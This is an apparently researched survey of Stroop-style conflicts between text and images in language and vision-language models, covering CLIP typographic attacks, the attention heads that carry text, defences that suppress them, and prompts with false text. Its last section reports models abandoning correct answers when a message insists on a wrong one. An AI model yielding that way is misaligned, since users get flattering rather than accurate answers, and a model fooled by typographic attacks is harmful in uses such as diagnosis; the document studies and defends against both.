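The smallest models answered congruent trials almost perfectly and got nearly all the incongruent ones wrong. The analogy with people fails here, because a person with almost no time to see the display can only guess, and so should score about 50 percent on both kinds of trial. Luo and colleagues attribute the models' scores to a strong bias towards one kind of processing, which a small model can carry out with very little computation.

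Comparing different models as if they were one person given more or less processing time is also a problem, because larger models usually differ from smaller ones in training data, image encoder and release date as well as size. The results are good evidence that the best models of early 2025 could handle a single conflicting colour word, but weaker evidence that they did so the way people do.

Luo and colleagues made the tasks harder by using "squared" versions, which psychologists had developed because the ordinary tasks are poor at measuring differences between individuals. In Stroop Squared, the model sees a coloured target word and has to pick, from two other coloured words, the one whose meaning matches the target's ink. If the target is BLUE in red ink, and the options are RED in blue ink and BLUE in red ink, the right answer is RED. To choose it, the model has to ignore the target's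 meaning and the options' ink.

No model scored near ceiling on both the fully congruent and the fully incongruent trials. The largest models did fairly well on the congruent trials but fell below chance on the incongruent ones, while most medium-sized models scored about 50 percent. GPT-4o, which solved the ordinary tasks, also had trouble with these trials. Luo (2025), a conference version of the study, describes the models' overall competence as limited.

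However, scores below chance on Stroop Squared may have a simpler cause than a failure to suppress reading. In the example above, the wrong option is an exact copy of the target. A model that ignored the rule and picked whichever option looked most like the target would get every trial of this kind wrong.

### A question written inside the picture

The tests so far put the question in the prompt and only the coloured word in the picture. *What Color Is the Text?* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with one in which the picture also contained the question "What color is the text?" in black letters. In that version, the prompt was only an instruction to answer the question in the picture.

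They used 59 colour names, many of them rare, such as gamboge and glaucous. Half of the 400 pairs of word and ink were fairly similar colours and half were more clearly different. A later version of the paper includes commercial models tested in April and May 2026. These are the text-dominance rates, in percent, for seven of the 16 models:

| Model | Different colours, question in prompt | Different colours, question in picture | Similar colours, question in prompt | Similar colours, question in picture |
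|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 16.5 | 47.0 | 34.5 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 14.5 | 70.5 | 3.5 | 62.5 |
| Qianfan-VL-8B | 5.0 | 80.5 | 11.0 | 83.5 |

Moving the question into the picture made all these models follow the word more often. Zhao and colleagues argue that the wording can't be responsible, because it was the same in both arrangements and the models seldom misunderstood it in the prompt. But the picture now contained two pieces of text, one of them black, so it was less clear which one "the text" meant. The model also had to read the question in the picture, which may encourage it to read the other words there too.

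Accuracy was very low throughout, usually below 15 percent, mainly because few models call a colour "denim" rather than "blue". Even with neutral words in place of colour names, the models rarely produced the exact name. To test whether they could perceive the colours, Zhao and colleagues grouped the 59 names into 11 basic families and kept only the pairs whose word and ink belonged to different families. Average accuracy with the question in the picture rose from 6.3 to 38.4 percent. The text-dominance rate stayed at 21.6 percent, so the rare names don't explain why models answered with the written word.

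Zhao and colleagues also separately analyzed the items that a model had named correctly when the question was in the prompt. When they moved the question into the picture, the models answered with the word on 51.9 percent of these items. This is the best evidence in the study that the word displaced an answer the model could otherwise give. But there were only 14 to 23 such items per model at each level of difficulty, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35.4 to 66.8 percent.

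The strongest models followed the word mainly when it named a colour similar to the one shown. GPT-5.2 answered with the word on 25 percent of items with similar colours but on only 4.5 percent with different ones. A person asked for the exact name of a pinkish red might also choose "cerise" after seeing CERISE written in it. Zhao and colleagues didn't test people, so it is hard to say how unusual the models' behaviour is. Similarity between colours doesn't explain the results for DeepSeek-VL2 or Qianfan-VL-8B, which followed the word on most items even when the colours were clearly different.

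Disrupting the letters usually reduced the effect, which supports the view that it comes from reading. GPT-4o's rate on similar colours fell from 47 to 2 percent when the order of the letters was reversed. Gemini 3 Flash's rate instead rose from 14 to 27.5 percent when the word appeared in mirror writing. In one example of its reasoning, the model turned the word back and then used its meaning.

### Colour labels in place of ink

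Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, removed the picture altogether. They adapted 13 psychological tasks to text and gave them to 54 open-weight language models with between 0.36 and 141 billion parameters. In their Stroop task, a written label states the colour of a word, and the model has to give the label and ignore the word. The models worked through trial sequences from an earlier study of people, which also supplied the human results:

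| | People, coloured words | Models, written labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on congruent trials | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy on incongruent trials | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Answers that match the word on incongruent trials | 4.2% | 37.6% |

About 84 percent of the models' errors on incongruent trials matched the word, compared with 56 percent of people's, so the models' errors were not random.

A text-only version of the Stroop test shows that a model can make Stroop-like errors without any weakness of vision. When a vision-language model names the word instead of the ink colour, its language model may therefore be part of the cause, even if its image encoder represents both accurately. A text-only version cannot measure how well a model perceives colour, and it leaves out the image encoder, where the word might override the ink colour before the language model is involved.

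These errors are also hard for the translation account of Stroop interference to explain, because the models confuse the label with the word even though the label needs no more conversion than the word does. They may be losing track of which piece of text the question is about. A person would probably find this version very easy, but Hou and colleagues didn't test anyone on it. Their human data come from people looking at real colours under time pressure that the models did not have.

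The gap between models and people was much smaller for larger models. Across all 54 models, conflict raised the error rate by 32 percentage points more than it did in people. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference was 4.3 points (interval −3.1 to 14.2), and only three showed more interference than people. This agrees with what Luo and colleagues found for pictures. The evidence that interference falls steadily with size is weaker, because Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend between interference and the number of parameters.

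A Stroop score may also measure something different in models than in people. The models that repeated lists of digits accurately tended to do well on the Stroop task, with a correlation of 0.44. In a sample of people, the correlation was only 0.06. A low score may therefore reflect general weakness more in a model than in a person.

The text version of the flanker task gave a less clear result. Conflict raised the models' error rate by 12.5 points and people's by 5.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But only 18 models did better than guessing on congruent rows, where every symbol gives the same answer. Conflict raised the error rate of these 18 by about 32 points more than it raised people's. The average for all the models looks close to people's because many of the models could not do the task even without conflict.

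### Lists of up to forty words

Stroop's students named the inks of a hundred words in a row, but most tests of models use one word at a time. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025, *Supplementary Materials*) posted an early summary of an experiment with longer lists in January 2025, and the finished paper, *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, appeared in PNAS Nexus in June 2026. The researchers showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pictures containing one to forty items and asked them either to read the words or to name the colours.

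*AI fails classic attention test*, a release from the journal PNAS Nexus, reports results for the lists that contained only incongruent words. GPT-4o named 91 percent of the ink colors correctly with five words, 57 percent with ten and 15 percent with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stable up to twenty words and fell to 24 percent at forty. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* gives the twenty-word scores as 22 percent for GPT-4o and 76 percent for Claude. It puts human accuracy at around 95 percent, even in tests that last up to an hour.

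The models did even worse on lists that mixed congruent and incongruent words, where their accuracy on the incongruent words dropped to nearly zero. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives lower figures for incongruent lists than the journal does: 1 percent for GPT-4o at twenty and forty words, and 10 percent for Claude at forty. These figures probably come from the mixed lists.

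The models could still read the words almost perfectly and accurately name the colours of congruent words. They also named the colours of strings of Xs almost without error. heise's *Stroop effect* explains that each string had as many Xs as the corresponding colour word had letters. The models could therefore see the colours, find their place in a long list and keep naming colours throughout it, but they failed when the word conflicted with the colour.

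### Whether transformers lack executive control

Patel, Wang and Fan think the reason is the design of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. In their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, they argue that transformers lack an explicit architecture for executive control, the ability to keep to an instructed task against a stronger habitual response. They conclude that transformers are fundamentally limited in resolving conflict over long contexts and fail to increase control as interference grows.

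One proposed difference is that a person's goal can give one kind of information priority from the outset and inhibit the habitual response, while a transformer can only give that response less weight. Some of the response's influence would then remain, and it could grow as the list of items gets longer.

A soft constraint cannot by itself explain why the models fail if it is enough to reproduce the human results. The network that Cohen and colleagues built to explain human performance also only weakens the word's influence, yet it names single inks correctly. The more relevant difference may be that the signal for "name the colour" stays constant in that network, while a transformer has to keep recovering the task from a growing sequence of text.

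The result with the Xs supports Patel and colleagues by showing that the conflict causes the collapse, not poor visual perception. It also shows that the models don't simply forget their instructions, since they can follow them for forty items when no word competes. What the models lack must be more specific than the ability to maintain a goal.

GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can get round the problem by writing a program that measures the colours, and it then performs the task flawlessly. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, much as a person might blur their vision so as not to read the words. That objection is reasonable if the test is meant to measure how well the network itself suppresses reading, but a program is a good solution if the aim is to find out whether an AI system can report the colours reliably. Patel also says that some of the models are inconsistent about using code,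 so a user cannot count on it.

The largest models that Luo and colleagues tested overcame the conflict on single words without being given a separate mechanism for executive control. But GPT-4o also solved the ordinary single-word task, and its performance still fell sharply on lists of ten or more words, so success on single words is weak evidence that a model can handle a list of forty.

Patel and colleagues mainly tested models that were well out of date when the paper appeared. They repeated the experiment on a smaller scale in September 2025 with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found only slight improvements. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which Zhao and colleagues tested on single words. None of the studies covers the frontier models of late 2026, so they show the collapse on long lists only for models up to autumn 2025.

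"We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," Patel told Dolan. Patel said more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, but sees this as a skill learned for one task, whereas human control is general. The claim of a fundamental limit is therefore hard to test with Stroop lists alone, because even a perfect score would be compatible with it. A better test would use conflicts that are unlikely to have appeared in training. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, 2026) also finds signs of weak attentional control in language models, but suggests that models trained to reason step by step may come to compensate for it.

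### Conflict monitoring and conflict adaptation

For people, one influential theory explains how control increases when it is needed. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed in 2001 that the brain monitors how strongly incompatible responses are active at the same time. With two possible responses, the amount of conflict is proportional to the product of their activations:

conflict ∝ a₁ · a₂

With the activations from the worked example of Cohen and colleagues' network, this product is 0.23 on an incongruent trial (0.63 × 0.37) and 0.15 on a congruent one (0.82 × 0.18). When conflict is high, the monitor strengthens attention to the task, which helps on the next trial.

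The theory predicts conflict adaptation, meaning that people will handle an incongruent trial better if the one before it was also incongruent. Gabriele Gratton, Michael Coles and Emanuel Donchin had reported this effect in 1992.

In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) looked for the same pattern in 13 open models. Each picture contained two coloured words, and the model had to name both inks in order. The two words had no colour in common, in ink or meaning, so the model could not benefit from repetition. Hu measured the log probability the model gave to the correct second colour. This can change even when the answer does not, so it is closer to response time than an error count is.

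Twelve of the 13 models assigned a higher probability to the correct second colour when the first word was also incongruent. The exception was the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which answered every trial correctly. Hu suspects the task was too easy for it to show the effect.

Hu then looked inside a smaller model, InternVL 3.5 4B, and found a group of internal features in two of its later layers that were more active when the first word was incongruent. Switching them off had these effects on errors in naming the second, incongruent word:

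| First word | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Removing the features hardly affected performance on congruent second words. This is evidence that the model contains something that helps specifically with conflict, and against the view that transformers have no such mechanism. But the features are also active in many unrelated contexts, and without them the model sometimes repeated the word "ink". They also cannot be the only source of the adaptation, because errors were still much rarer after an incongruent first word when the features were removed.

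Hu points out that the first conflict may simply make the task clearer. If the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" is correct whether the task is to read the word or name the ink. If the ink is blue, the answer "blue" is correct only for naming the ink. That answer stays in the model's input when it goes on to the second word, and gives it an example of what to do.

The same process could explain why Patel and colleagues' models did worse on mixed lists. Every correct answer in an incongruent list is an example of naming the ink, but the correct answer to a congruent word in a mixed list is the same whether the model names the ink or reads the word. A mistake would then add an example of the wrong task, and longer lists give more opportunities for one. Researchers could test this by replacing a model's earlier answers with correct ones and checking whether its later answers improve.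 People also show less interference when most of the words in a list are incongruent, so the difference between pure and mixed lists runs in the same direction in models and people, although people don't show the collapse.

Pairing two different tasks could help to separate general control from this kind of imitation. *Influence of homophone processing during auditory language comprehension on executive control processes* describes eye-tracking experiments by Hsu and Novick in which an incongruent Stroop trial helped people interpret a difficult sentence that followed. If a model only learns from its first answer that it should name ink colours, an incongruent Stroop trial should not help it interpret a sentence.

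## How written words dominate an image encoder's representation

Some units inside CLIP respond both to a thing and to its written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) called them multimodal neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One responded to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers had found human neurons that fire for the same concept in photographs, drawings and words.

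Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read. When the team found that it was using text to classify images, Radford suggested studying typographic attacks. In the best-known example, an apple has a handwritten note on it with the word "iPod". The Decoder reports that CLIP classified this apple as an iPod, and that it classified a picture of a poodle as a piggy bank when dollar signs were added.

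Answers that follow the written word can get very high scores. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* includes a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written across it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a score of 95.5 percent and "meerkat" 0.2 percent.

### How a label changes the winning caption

CLIP picks the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how a written label can affect the choice. Suppose the caption "apple" has the vector (1, 0) and the caption "iPod" has the vector (0, 1).

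| Picture | Image vector | Score for "apple" | Score for "iPod" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Apple with the note | (3, 5) | 0.51 | 0.86 |

In this example, the note adds 4 to the second number and leaves the first unchanged. The score for "apple" still falls because the longer vector now points mostly towards "iPod". A wrong answer therefore doesn't mean that the encoder has lost the information about the apple.

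The percentages also exaggerate the difference between CLIP's cosines. To convert the cosines into percentages, CLIP multiplies each one by about 100 and gives each caption a share proportional to e raised to the result. The meerkat's 95.5 and 0.2 percent differ by a factor of about 480. The natural logarithm of 480 is about 6.2, so a gap of only about 0.06 between the two cosines would produce these percentages.

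It is also debatable whether "iPod" is a mistake. The picture contains that word, and CLIP had to choose one short label without being told whether to describe the object or the writing. Stroop tests of these encoders have the same problem.

### Coloured words shown to CLIP and SigLIP-2

Teker and colleagues tested CLIP and SigLIP-2, a newer contrastive encoder from Google, on the 100 coloured words that they also gave to generative models. They compared each picture with the ten captions about the ink and, separately, with ten about the word ("The text says RED"). Both encoders got every congruent picture right. These are the results for the 90 incongruent ones:

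| | CLIP | SigLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct caption about the word | 97.8% | 100% |
| Correct caption about the ink | 20.0% | 5.6% |

SigLIP-2 scored below the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten colours, so it must have systematically chosen wrong captions. On a larger set of 23,338 pictures with varied backgrounds and colour tones, CLIP scored 99.5 percent for words and 15.9 percent for ink colour.

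An earlier test gave similar results. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, varied the font, size and position of colour words. On white backgrounds, CLIP chose the written colour for 81.1 percent of the pictures and the ink colour for 16.7 percent.

Teker and colleagues made the letters fainter to test whether the effect depends on legibility. The share of CLIP's answers that matched the word fell from 87.8 percent at high contrast to 67.8 percent at low contrast. When the letters were the same colour as the background, CLIP always named the colour. This shows that CLIP can recognise the colours, but a picture filled with one colour contains far more of it than a few letters do. SigLIP-2's results were less orderly, with colour winning two thirds of the comparisons at low contrast but only a ninth when the letters matched the background, where most comparisons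 were ties.

The pseudoword control is more informative because it keeps the letters visible. Teker and colleagues replaced the colour words with scrambled strings such as GRIV and GREL, in the same size and position. CLIP then named the ink colour for 78 percent of the pictures. CLIP can therefore detect the colour of thin letters, at least when no colour word competes.

### What the captions contribute

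In another control, Teker and colleagues printed the made-up word "zarp" in all ten inks and added "zarp" to the list of possible colours. CLIP chose "zarp" every time, which makes it doubtful that a colour word's meaning overrides the ink, as the pseudoword result seems to show.

CLIP seems to give higher scores to captions that contain the string printed in the picture, whether or not the string means anything. The nonsense string GRIV may have had little effect only because none of the captions contained it. The caption "The text is written in red color" could score high because it describes the ink or because its word "red" matches the printed word RED, and the test cannot separate these two reasons.

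The low ink scores are therefore good evidence that written text strongly influences the image vector. They are much weaker evidence of a Stroop effect in the human sense, where someone knows the task is to name the ink but the word still interferes.

Captions can specify a task in simpler pictures. Arias and colleagues showed CLIP a coloured shape on a background of another colour. With captions beginning "The color of the object is", it chose the shape's colour 83.4 percent of the time. With "The color of the background is", it chose the background's colour 81.3 percent of the time. (White, grey and black were an exception, as CLIP almost never named them when a brighter colour was present.)

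The wording mattered much less when the picture contained a colour word. Here the word's meaning, its ink and the background were three different colours, and these are the percentages of answers that matched each:

| Caption | Word | Background | Ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text says … | 85.2 | 14.0 | 0.8 |
| The colour name alone | 77.1 | 21.8 | 1.1 |
| The color of the background is … | 59.6 | 38.6 | 1.7 |
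| The word is written in … font | 59.5 | 38.0 | 2.4 |

Asking about the background and asking about the font produced almost the same answers. A caption could direct the comparison towards a shape or its background, but not when the image contained a word.

The translation account of human interference suggests a fairer test. Durgin's students showed almost no Stroop interference when they pointed to a matching colour instead of naming it. The equivalent for CLIP would be to compare a coloured word with plain patches of colour, so that the possible answers contain no words. Teker and colleagues computed vectors for such patches but compared them only with one another. If the word RED in blue ink were closer to a red patch than to a blue one, string matching could not explain the result.

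### When a colour or icon beats the word

In Arias and colleagues' pictures, with the caption about the font, CLIP chose the background's colour sixteen times as often as the ink's, although the caption described the ink. Both are colours, but the background covers more of the picture, so some of the word's advantage over the ink probably comes from how little of the picture the ink fills, as the salience account would predict.

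Teker and colleagues also used an image generator to make ten more realistic pictures. They compared each with one caption about the writing and one about the main visual cue, usually a colour. The visual caption won in five cases:

- STOP on a green background
- a low-battery message with a green icon
- OFF in green neon
- GO on a red traffic light
- CONNECTED beside a crossed-out red wifi icon

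For the wifi icon, the visual caption received 99.98 percent. The writing won for DO NOT ENTER on a green sign, LEFT beside an arrow pointing right, and a speed limit of 120 on blue. It also won for EXIT and DO NOT ENTER on red signs, but red suits both, so they are hardly conflicts.

Ten pictures are too few to estimate how often CLIP follows a visual cue over legible text, but enough to show that it sometimes does. Teker and colleagues attribute the differences to salience, saying that CLIP follows the word on text-heavy signs and the visual cue on signs with icons or strong colours. They did not measure salience independently, so their explanation is hard to check. For instance, it isn't obvious why CLIP should follow the colour green over the word STOP but not over DO NOT ENTER.

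### Word and ink directions in CLIP's vectors

To find out why ink colour has so little influence, Teker and colleagues looked at how CLIP's image vectors change when the word or the ink colour changes. They first compared plain colours, grey words and coloured words. Adding words to the colours increased the differences between vectors more than adding colours to the words did.

They then edited the vectors directly. For each word and each ink colour, they averaged the vectors of pictures that had it, and kept only the components that stayed stable across those pictures. An edit subtracts the average for one colour and adds the average for another:

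E′ = E − μ(source) + μ(target)

For example, the goal of an edit might be to change the written word RED to BLUE, or red ink to blue ink. The edit succeeded if the edited vector was closer to the target caption than to the source caption. The last column gives the average gap between those two similarity scores.

| Edit | Mean length | Success rate | Score for target minus score for source |
|---|---|---|---|
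| Word | 6.36 | 100% | +0.093 |
| Ink | 2.99 | 36.7% | −0.002 |
| Both | – | 100% | +0.117 |

The word edits moved the vector more than twice as far as the ink edits. The ink vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.79 (an angle of about 38 degrees), so it is hard to move towards one ink colour without also moving towards the others.

The ink edits must have failed partly because of their direction, not just their length. Teker and colleagues also tried edits at up to twice the normal strength, which would make an ink edit about as long as a normal word edit. The ink edits still did no better than chance, and became unstable at the higher strengths.

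The method may underestimate ink, however. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that their averages could miss colour information spread widely across the vector. Keeping only the stable components could make this worse, because red ink appears with ten different words, so any component the words change will vary a lot and drop out. The main text also says they averaged every picture with a given ink, but an appendix says they averaged only congruent pictures, in which the word and the ink always change together.

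The edits therefore show that CLIP represents words in a way that is easy to isolate and change, but it may still represent ink color well. A linear probe trained to identify the ink color would test that more directly. Teker and colleagues edited only CLIP's vectors, so SigLIP-2's geometry could differ.

### The attention heads that carry text

Many versions of CLIP use a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and adds a position called the class token or summary token. Attention heads bring information from the patches to this token, and its final state becomes the image vector. A written word can therefore affect the vector only through these heads.

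In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced this route in five models of different sizes. They took pictures from 100 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and wrote the name of a wrong class on each. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the summary token, one to identify the object and one to identify the written name. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across the layers. Accuracy for the written name was low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99 percent at the end.

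They then looked for the heads responsible. They placed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of the summary token's attention to the picture went to the text:

text score of a head = attention to text patches / attention to all patches

A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The written name became easy to identify only after the layers containing these heads.

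Attention to text doesn't prove that a head passes on what the text says, so Hufe and colleagues disabled heads and measured the effect on accuracy. Their procedure starts with the head that has the highest text score and works down the list:

1. Disable the head by setting its contribution to the summary token to zero.
2. Keep it disabled only if accuracy on the pictures with misleading names improves.
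3. Stop if accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by a full percentage point, or if ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

This disabled 8 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest model and 26 of the 576 in the largest. The biggest gain in accuracy on the altered ImageNet pictures was 22.06 points, from 46.7 to 68.8 percent. The same model lost 0.66 points on ordinary pictures. On photographs of objects with real handwritten notes, the gains ranged from 9 to 31 points.

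Hufe and colleagues also left the selected heads on and varied how much of the summary token's attention those heads directed to the token itself instead of the patches. The misleading names became less effective as the patches received less attention. This graded response is strong evidence that these heads carry the text that causes the errors.

These errors could affect medical diagnosis. In a CLIP-based model for diagnosing skin lesions, adding misleading text reduced accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1 to 62.1 percent. Disabling the selected heads raised accuracy to 81.4 percent.

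A simpler defence worked better than disabling heads on the altered ImageNet pictures. Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find the writing and blurred it before the picture reached CLIP. In the model with the 22-point gain, blurring raised accuracy to 79.6 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for disabling heads. Blurring has to be repeated for every picture, while the heads need to be found only once. Disabling the heads also makes CLIP worse at reading, but it is more useful as evidence of where the problem arises.

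Cohen and colleagues' network also keeps its word pathway weak while it names the ink color, but the instruction to read strengthens that pathway again. The disabled heads in CLIP, by contrast, stay disabled even when the text matters.

### Finding the reading heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled pictures to decide which heads to disable. In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues described a search that requires only the text's location in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They added text to the edges of 1,280 unlabelled pictures and examined the heads in the last fifth of the network.

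The search measures what a head passes on as well as where it attends. It draws many random directions in the space of the head's output and asks how much extra attention to each patch would increase the output in that direction. For patch *j*, the answer is

a_j · (v_j − F)

where a_j is the attention the patch already receives, v_j is what it contributes in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average contribution of all patches. If a patch has 20 percent of the attention and contributes 5 when the average is 2, its value is 0.2 × (5 − 2) = 0.6. A patch that the head ignores gets a value near zero, and so does one that contributes only an average amount.

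Liu and colleagues compared the positive values of text patches with those of other patches and averaged the results over the random directions. By default, they selected heads that scored more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. In those heads, they then moved all of the summary token's attention from the patches to the token itself. Finding the heads took less than a minute per model.

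A second method followed in November. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) replaced the random directions with learned features. They trained a small network to describe each head's output using a few active features from a large set, then looked at which pictures activated each feature most.

The "clarity score" is the average cosine between the CLIP vectors of the pictures that a feature groups together. A feature for Siamese cats groups pictures that look alike, while a feature for text may group a product label, a book cover and a watermark, which have little in common apart from the writing. Heads with unusually low scores are therefore likely to be reading heads. This version needs neither labels nor added text. The November study also tried the text-attribution score from July on the learned features.

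The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for five CLIP models. RTA-100 is a set of 1,000 pictures with misleading labels. The edited scenes are ImageNet pictures to which an image generator added neon signs, billboards and other writing. The Dyslexify figures come from the November study.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Edited scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
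| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, July | 81.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, November, clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 75.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, November, text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 76.7 |

The label-free methods beat Dyslexify on misleading text and did slightly worse on ordinary pictures. The same group developed both label-free methods and reran Dyslexify in its own setup. Dyslexify's published average on RTA-100 is 68.5 percent, obtained with more data, so its real disadvantage may be smaller. The quick July search did at least as well on misleading text as the more elaborate November method.

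The largest gain in the November study was 46.9 points, for one model on a small set of photographs with sticky notes. The largest loss on ordinary pictures was 3.3 points, in the biggest model when heads were chosen by the clarity score. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures. Across the five models, using the clarity score with this adjustment reduced performance on ordinary pictures by 0.2 points and still achieved 67.7 percent on RTA-100.

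A control experiment tested whether disabling any group of late heads would help, using 20 random groups of the same size for each model. Across models, the average change in accuracy on pictures with misleading text ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points. The choice of heads therefore matters a great deal in CLIP.

These heads seem to respond to writing in general, not only to meaningful words. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the heads' ranking hardly changed in the smallest model (a correlation of 0.98) and changed moderately in a larger one (0.79). This agrees with the "zarp" result. The heads may carry letter shapes to the image vector, and the conflict may arise when a caption contains the same word.

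The defences transfer poorly to generative models, which usually receive the vectors of all the patches instead of just the summary token. When the July study disabled the selected heads' output at every position in the image encoders of seven such models, accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. In the November study, disabling random heads in the same layers of a Gemma 3 model worked about as well as disabling the selected ones on the easy and medium questions, and clearly worse only on the hard ones. One likely reason is that the patches showing the letters contain them from the start, so the language model can read them there even if no head copies them elsewhere.

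## How text in the prompt overrides what a model sees

A false sentence in the prompt bypasses the image encoder and its reading heads, so it can conflict with the picture only in the language model.

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten vision-language models questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and the brands of websites. For each question about a photograph, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and a similar one that supported a wrong answer. A third version of the prompt contained an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The prompts warned that the text could contain errors.

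These three kinds of text correspond to congruent, incongruent and neutral trials, so accuracy gives the same scores as in the Stroop task. These are the percentages for two of the models on photographs:

| Model | Unrelated text | Accurate text | False text | Interference | Facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.4 | 92.3 | 28.7 | 50.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 83.7 | 92.8 | 50.8 | 32.9 | 9.1 |

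With no added text, the two models scored 79.5 and 85.5 percent, so extra text hardly distracts them unless it suggests an answer. Facilitation is about a quarter as large as interference, which resembles the human pattern. But LLaVA-NeXT-7B could gain at most 20.6 points and lose as many as 79.4, so the imbalance may come from the limits of the scale.

Deng and colleagues' main measure is the text preference ratio. They put each question to the model with only the picture and with only the text, and keep the items on which the two answers differ. Then they count which answer the model gives when it has both:

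text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

Unlike the text-dominance rate, this ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. A model that gives 30 text answers, 50 image answers and 20 others has a text-dominance rate of 30 percent but a text preference ratio of 37.5 percent. The results with false text, in percent, were:

| Model | Accuracy on photographs, no text | Accuracy on photographs, false text | Text preference, photographs | Text preference, website brands |
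|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 7.5 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 | 6.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 59.2 |

False text had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet's accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B's answers matched the image more than twice as often as they matched the text, but its accuracy still fell by 35 points, probably because the false text led to many answers that matched neither exactly.

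In the website task, the text was the page's HTML code and the picture was a screenshot. Most of the models in the table followed the screenshot nearly every time. But screenshots usually show the brand's name, so the task may partly test one piece of text against another.

An instruction to focus on the image had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference was 16.8 percent when the prompt said to focus on the text and 14.2 percent when it said to focus on the image. Size mattered more: with false text, the ratio for LLaVA-NeXT fell from 85.5 percent at 7 billion parameters to 67.6 percent at 34 billion. Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when it came before the image. (Deng and colleagues also reduced text preference by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples.)

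### Persuading a model to change its answer

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, used a stricter screen. From 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, they kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly without any misleading text. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four messages in favour of a plausible wrong option. One simply insisted on it, one argued from supposed details of the picture, one claimed expertise, and one used emotional language. Accuracy after a single message, in percent, was:

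| Model | Insistence | Emotion | Expertise | Argument | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 90.7 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 79.6 | 69.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6 | 79.1 | 58.7 | 45.4 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 23.3 | 16.6 | 10.5 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| All 11 models | 50.9 | 61.5 | 51.3 | 43.5 | 51.7 |

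GPT-4o gave up most of its correct answers when the message only insisted on the wrong answer, but few when the message described invented details. Insistence alone contains no evidence, so if the model were weighing evidence, the invented details should have changed more of its answers. The insistent message probably works more like a demand from the user. The other three messages also ended by saying that "we have to accept" the wrong answer, so the whole test measures compliance as well as text dominance.

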